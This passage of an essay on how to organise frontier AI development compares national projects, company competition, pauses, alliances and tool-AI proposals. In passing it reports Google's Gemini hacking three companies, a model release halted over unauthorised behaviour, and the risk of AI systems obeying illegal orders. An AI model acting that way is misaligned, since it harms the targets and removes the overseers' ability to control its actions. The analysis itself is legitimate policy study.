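| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful permanent regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
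| States prepare for and then agree to a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who want a halt, not measurements. People can agree with them and still disagree about a national programme, because the ratings give a reason to prefer it to the present arrangement only to someone who mainly fears criminals getting hold of a dangerous model, not to someone who mainly fears war or dictatorship. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI the same under both, because a national project would probably be in a hurry too. They allow that a government that wanted a halt could stop one programme more easily than many companies.

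### Who would command the system?

A single programme would put the country's most capable AI under one chain of command. If AI had also replaced the officers and officials who might refuse to cooperate, a president could order surveillance of opponents or ignore a court without having to persuade anyone. This assumes that the systems would obey illegal orders and that the president could take control of them without the staff noticing.

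Davidson and Hadshar think having several projects would offer some protection against misuse. If one company's leaders or one agency misused their system, others could use systems of similar ability to detect or resist the misuse. Customers could also go elsewhere. This protection weakens if one company gets far ahead, because its chief executive would then hold the same power with fewer legal checks than a president. A merger would guarantee that concentration of power, which is only a risk under competition.

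A state programme would also have fewer outside critics. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed this four months later, only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Benton and Jacob Coxon, another researcher who left Anthropic that week, criticised the company in public. Someone who resigned from a classified project could say far less, and reporters would have trouble knowing what to ask.

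### What did the companies' pauses cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some of their work, so competing companies can at least slow down briefly. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. On 28 September, it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

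OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. The company complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It wants developers to agree on thresholds of ability that no one may pass without adequate safeguards. It suggests measuring ability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI published its own scores despite their value to competitors, but announced no new delay.

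Anthropic did announce a delay the same day. Dario Amodei said the company would put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety and security projects, and that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

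The direct cost of Anthropic's delay is probably small. Six weeks of all its research computing would cost about $1.4 billion at the rate of early 2026, less than 2% of what it raised in its share sale. The actual loss should be much smaller, because the company can use the chips for other work. Losing ground to competitors could hurt it more. Amodei said leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could halve a three-month lead. The delay would also take up between a ninth and a quarter of the six to twelve months by which he thinks US models usually lead Chinese ones.

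The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, but this doesn't show that investors welcomed caution. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, which forced index funds to buy them.

Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knows when it had planned to begin. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. It kept releasing products during the delay, including two new models on 9 November. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, so the delay is probably real, but Anthropic set its length and will decide when to end it.

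The company has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how much longer he thinks Anthropic could wait if its competitors had to do the same. He told readers not to trust self-regulation "as a complete solution".

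Independent checks are still weak. Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI also agreed to this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that compulsory risk reports would restrain a developer determined to write them in bad faith.

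These pauses also did not stop progress. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week pause loses progress that would have taken about twelve weeks a year ago, but the company can make it up in six.

### Could a programme under military pressure stop?

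A simple inequality shows what a developer has to weigh when it decides whether to pause. Let d be the amount by which a pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe, and C the harm a catastrophe would do. Let q be the amount by which the pause would raise the chance that a rival wins, and L the harm of that. On these terms, pausing is worth it if

d × C > q × L

Suppose a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the chance that a rival wins by ten. The developer should then pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as losing.

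A government should take C more seriously than a company does, because it is responsible for everyone the catastrophe would hurt, while a company can lose only what it owns. A single national programme also has no domestic rival, which lowers q. But a government may believe that losing the race means losing the country's security, while a company would lose customers. An official who agrees with Bessent that nothing else would matter puts L close to C, and in this example would never pause. If the programme alarmed China into moving faster, q would also rise.

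The programme would be freer to slow down in some practical ways. It would have no creditors to repay and no quarterly results to announce. It could also set its own pace, while US companies that want to agree on a slower one may need a waiver from antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. The president could stop the programme with one order. But a programme that cost 0.4% of GDP would spend about $14 billion in six weeks, and if it paused, officials would have to explain to Congress why the most expensive machines in the country were idle.

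People working on a military programme would have less freedom to refuse the government's demands. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's terms because it had other customers. A company whose models the government had paid for might breach its contract by stopping work, and the government could replace managers who objected.

Earlier state programmes give mixed evidence. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, had left the previous winter after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but his colleagues stayed. NASA had no competitors for the Space Shuttle's government missions, yet its managers were under pressure to launch often. In January 1986 they launched Challenger despite warnings from a contractor's engineers that cold weather might damage the rocket's seals,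 and seven people died. After the accident, NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months, longer than any AI company has yet paused.

In 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the US programme for offensive biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons had little military use, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but secretly expanded its programme. A president could therefore stop a military AI programme, but would find it much harder if the generals thought AGI was decisive and could not check what China was doing.

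Current officials seem less willing to slow down than the companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's September proposal within two days, while Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes an industry that fears AI and governments that do not, and quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Chief executives may find it easy to support a slowdown they expect governments to block. But if this administration had been running the only American programme, probably no one would have ordered the September pause.

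### Other ways to organise the work

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. He compares this with a Manhattan Project and an international laboratory like CERN. Companies would work under rules set by their home government. Foreign shareholders would gain if a company succeeded, so their governments would have less reason to sabotage it. The model also uses existing laws and markets, which matters if AGI comes soon.

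Anthropic's share sale is a small step in this direction, since global index funds now own part of the company. But a few per cent of the profits would not reassure a government that feared for its survival. The home government could still seize the company or forbid it to serve foreigners, and people in poor countries would own very little. Wide shareholding wouldn't make the company more careful either, because investors in Cairo or Jakarta could want faster growth as much as investors in New York do.

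An alliance could also share control. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project, expand it if it went well, absorb the remaining projects and eventually make agreements with adversaries. Countries would join to get advanced chips. An international agency would inspect data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

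Belfield believes such a partnership would be more legitimate and less threatening than an American project. Allies could object to a reckless step, but their objections would count only if they supplied something the project needed, such as the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips. China might see an alliance as a larger threat than an American project. The plan also assumes that frontier training will continue to need huge, visible data centres. Its institutions could take years or decades to build, which is too long if AGI arrives this decade.

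A government could instead leave AGI development to companies and pay only for safety research. Research on how to verify AI agreements between states would be a good use of the money, because no company can sell the result to ordinary customers. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were much harder to detect. States have a similar problem with AI today, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers. Better inspection methods would allow them to agree on more restrictions. Safety grants would not by themselves make any company wait for the results, and companies might use safer training methods as a reason to go faster.

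In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for ruling out AGI and building "Tool AI", meaning systems that people can reliably control. He defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and thinks AI is much safer if at least one of the three is limited. His main proposals are legal limits rather than public spending, including a cap of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model, which was more than any model had used when he wrote. He also calls for new forms of public and non-profit AI development.

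Public money could fund many such tools. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. Most of the Genesis Mission already funds AI for particular scientific problems, though its rules don't exclude more general systems. Aguirre admits that improving one of the three qualities tends to increase the others, so keeping a tool within its limits is difficult. A government that funded only controllable AI would have to test the finished models for autonomy and be willing to stop funding any that failed.
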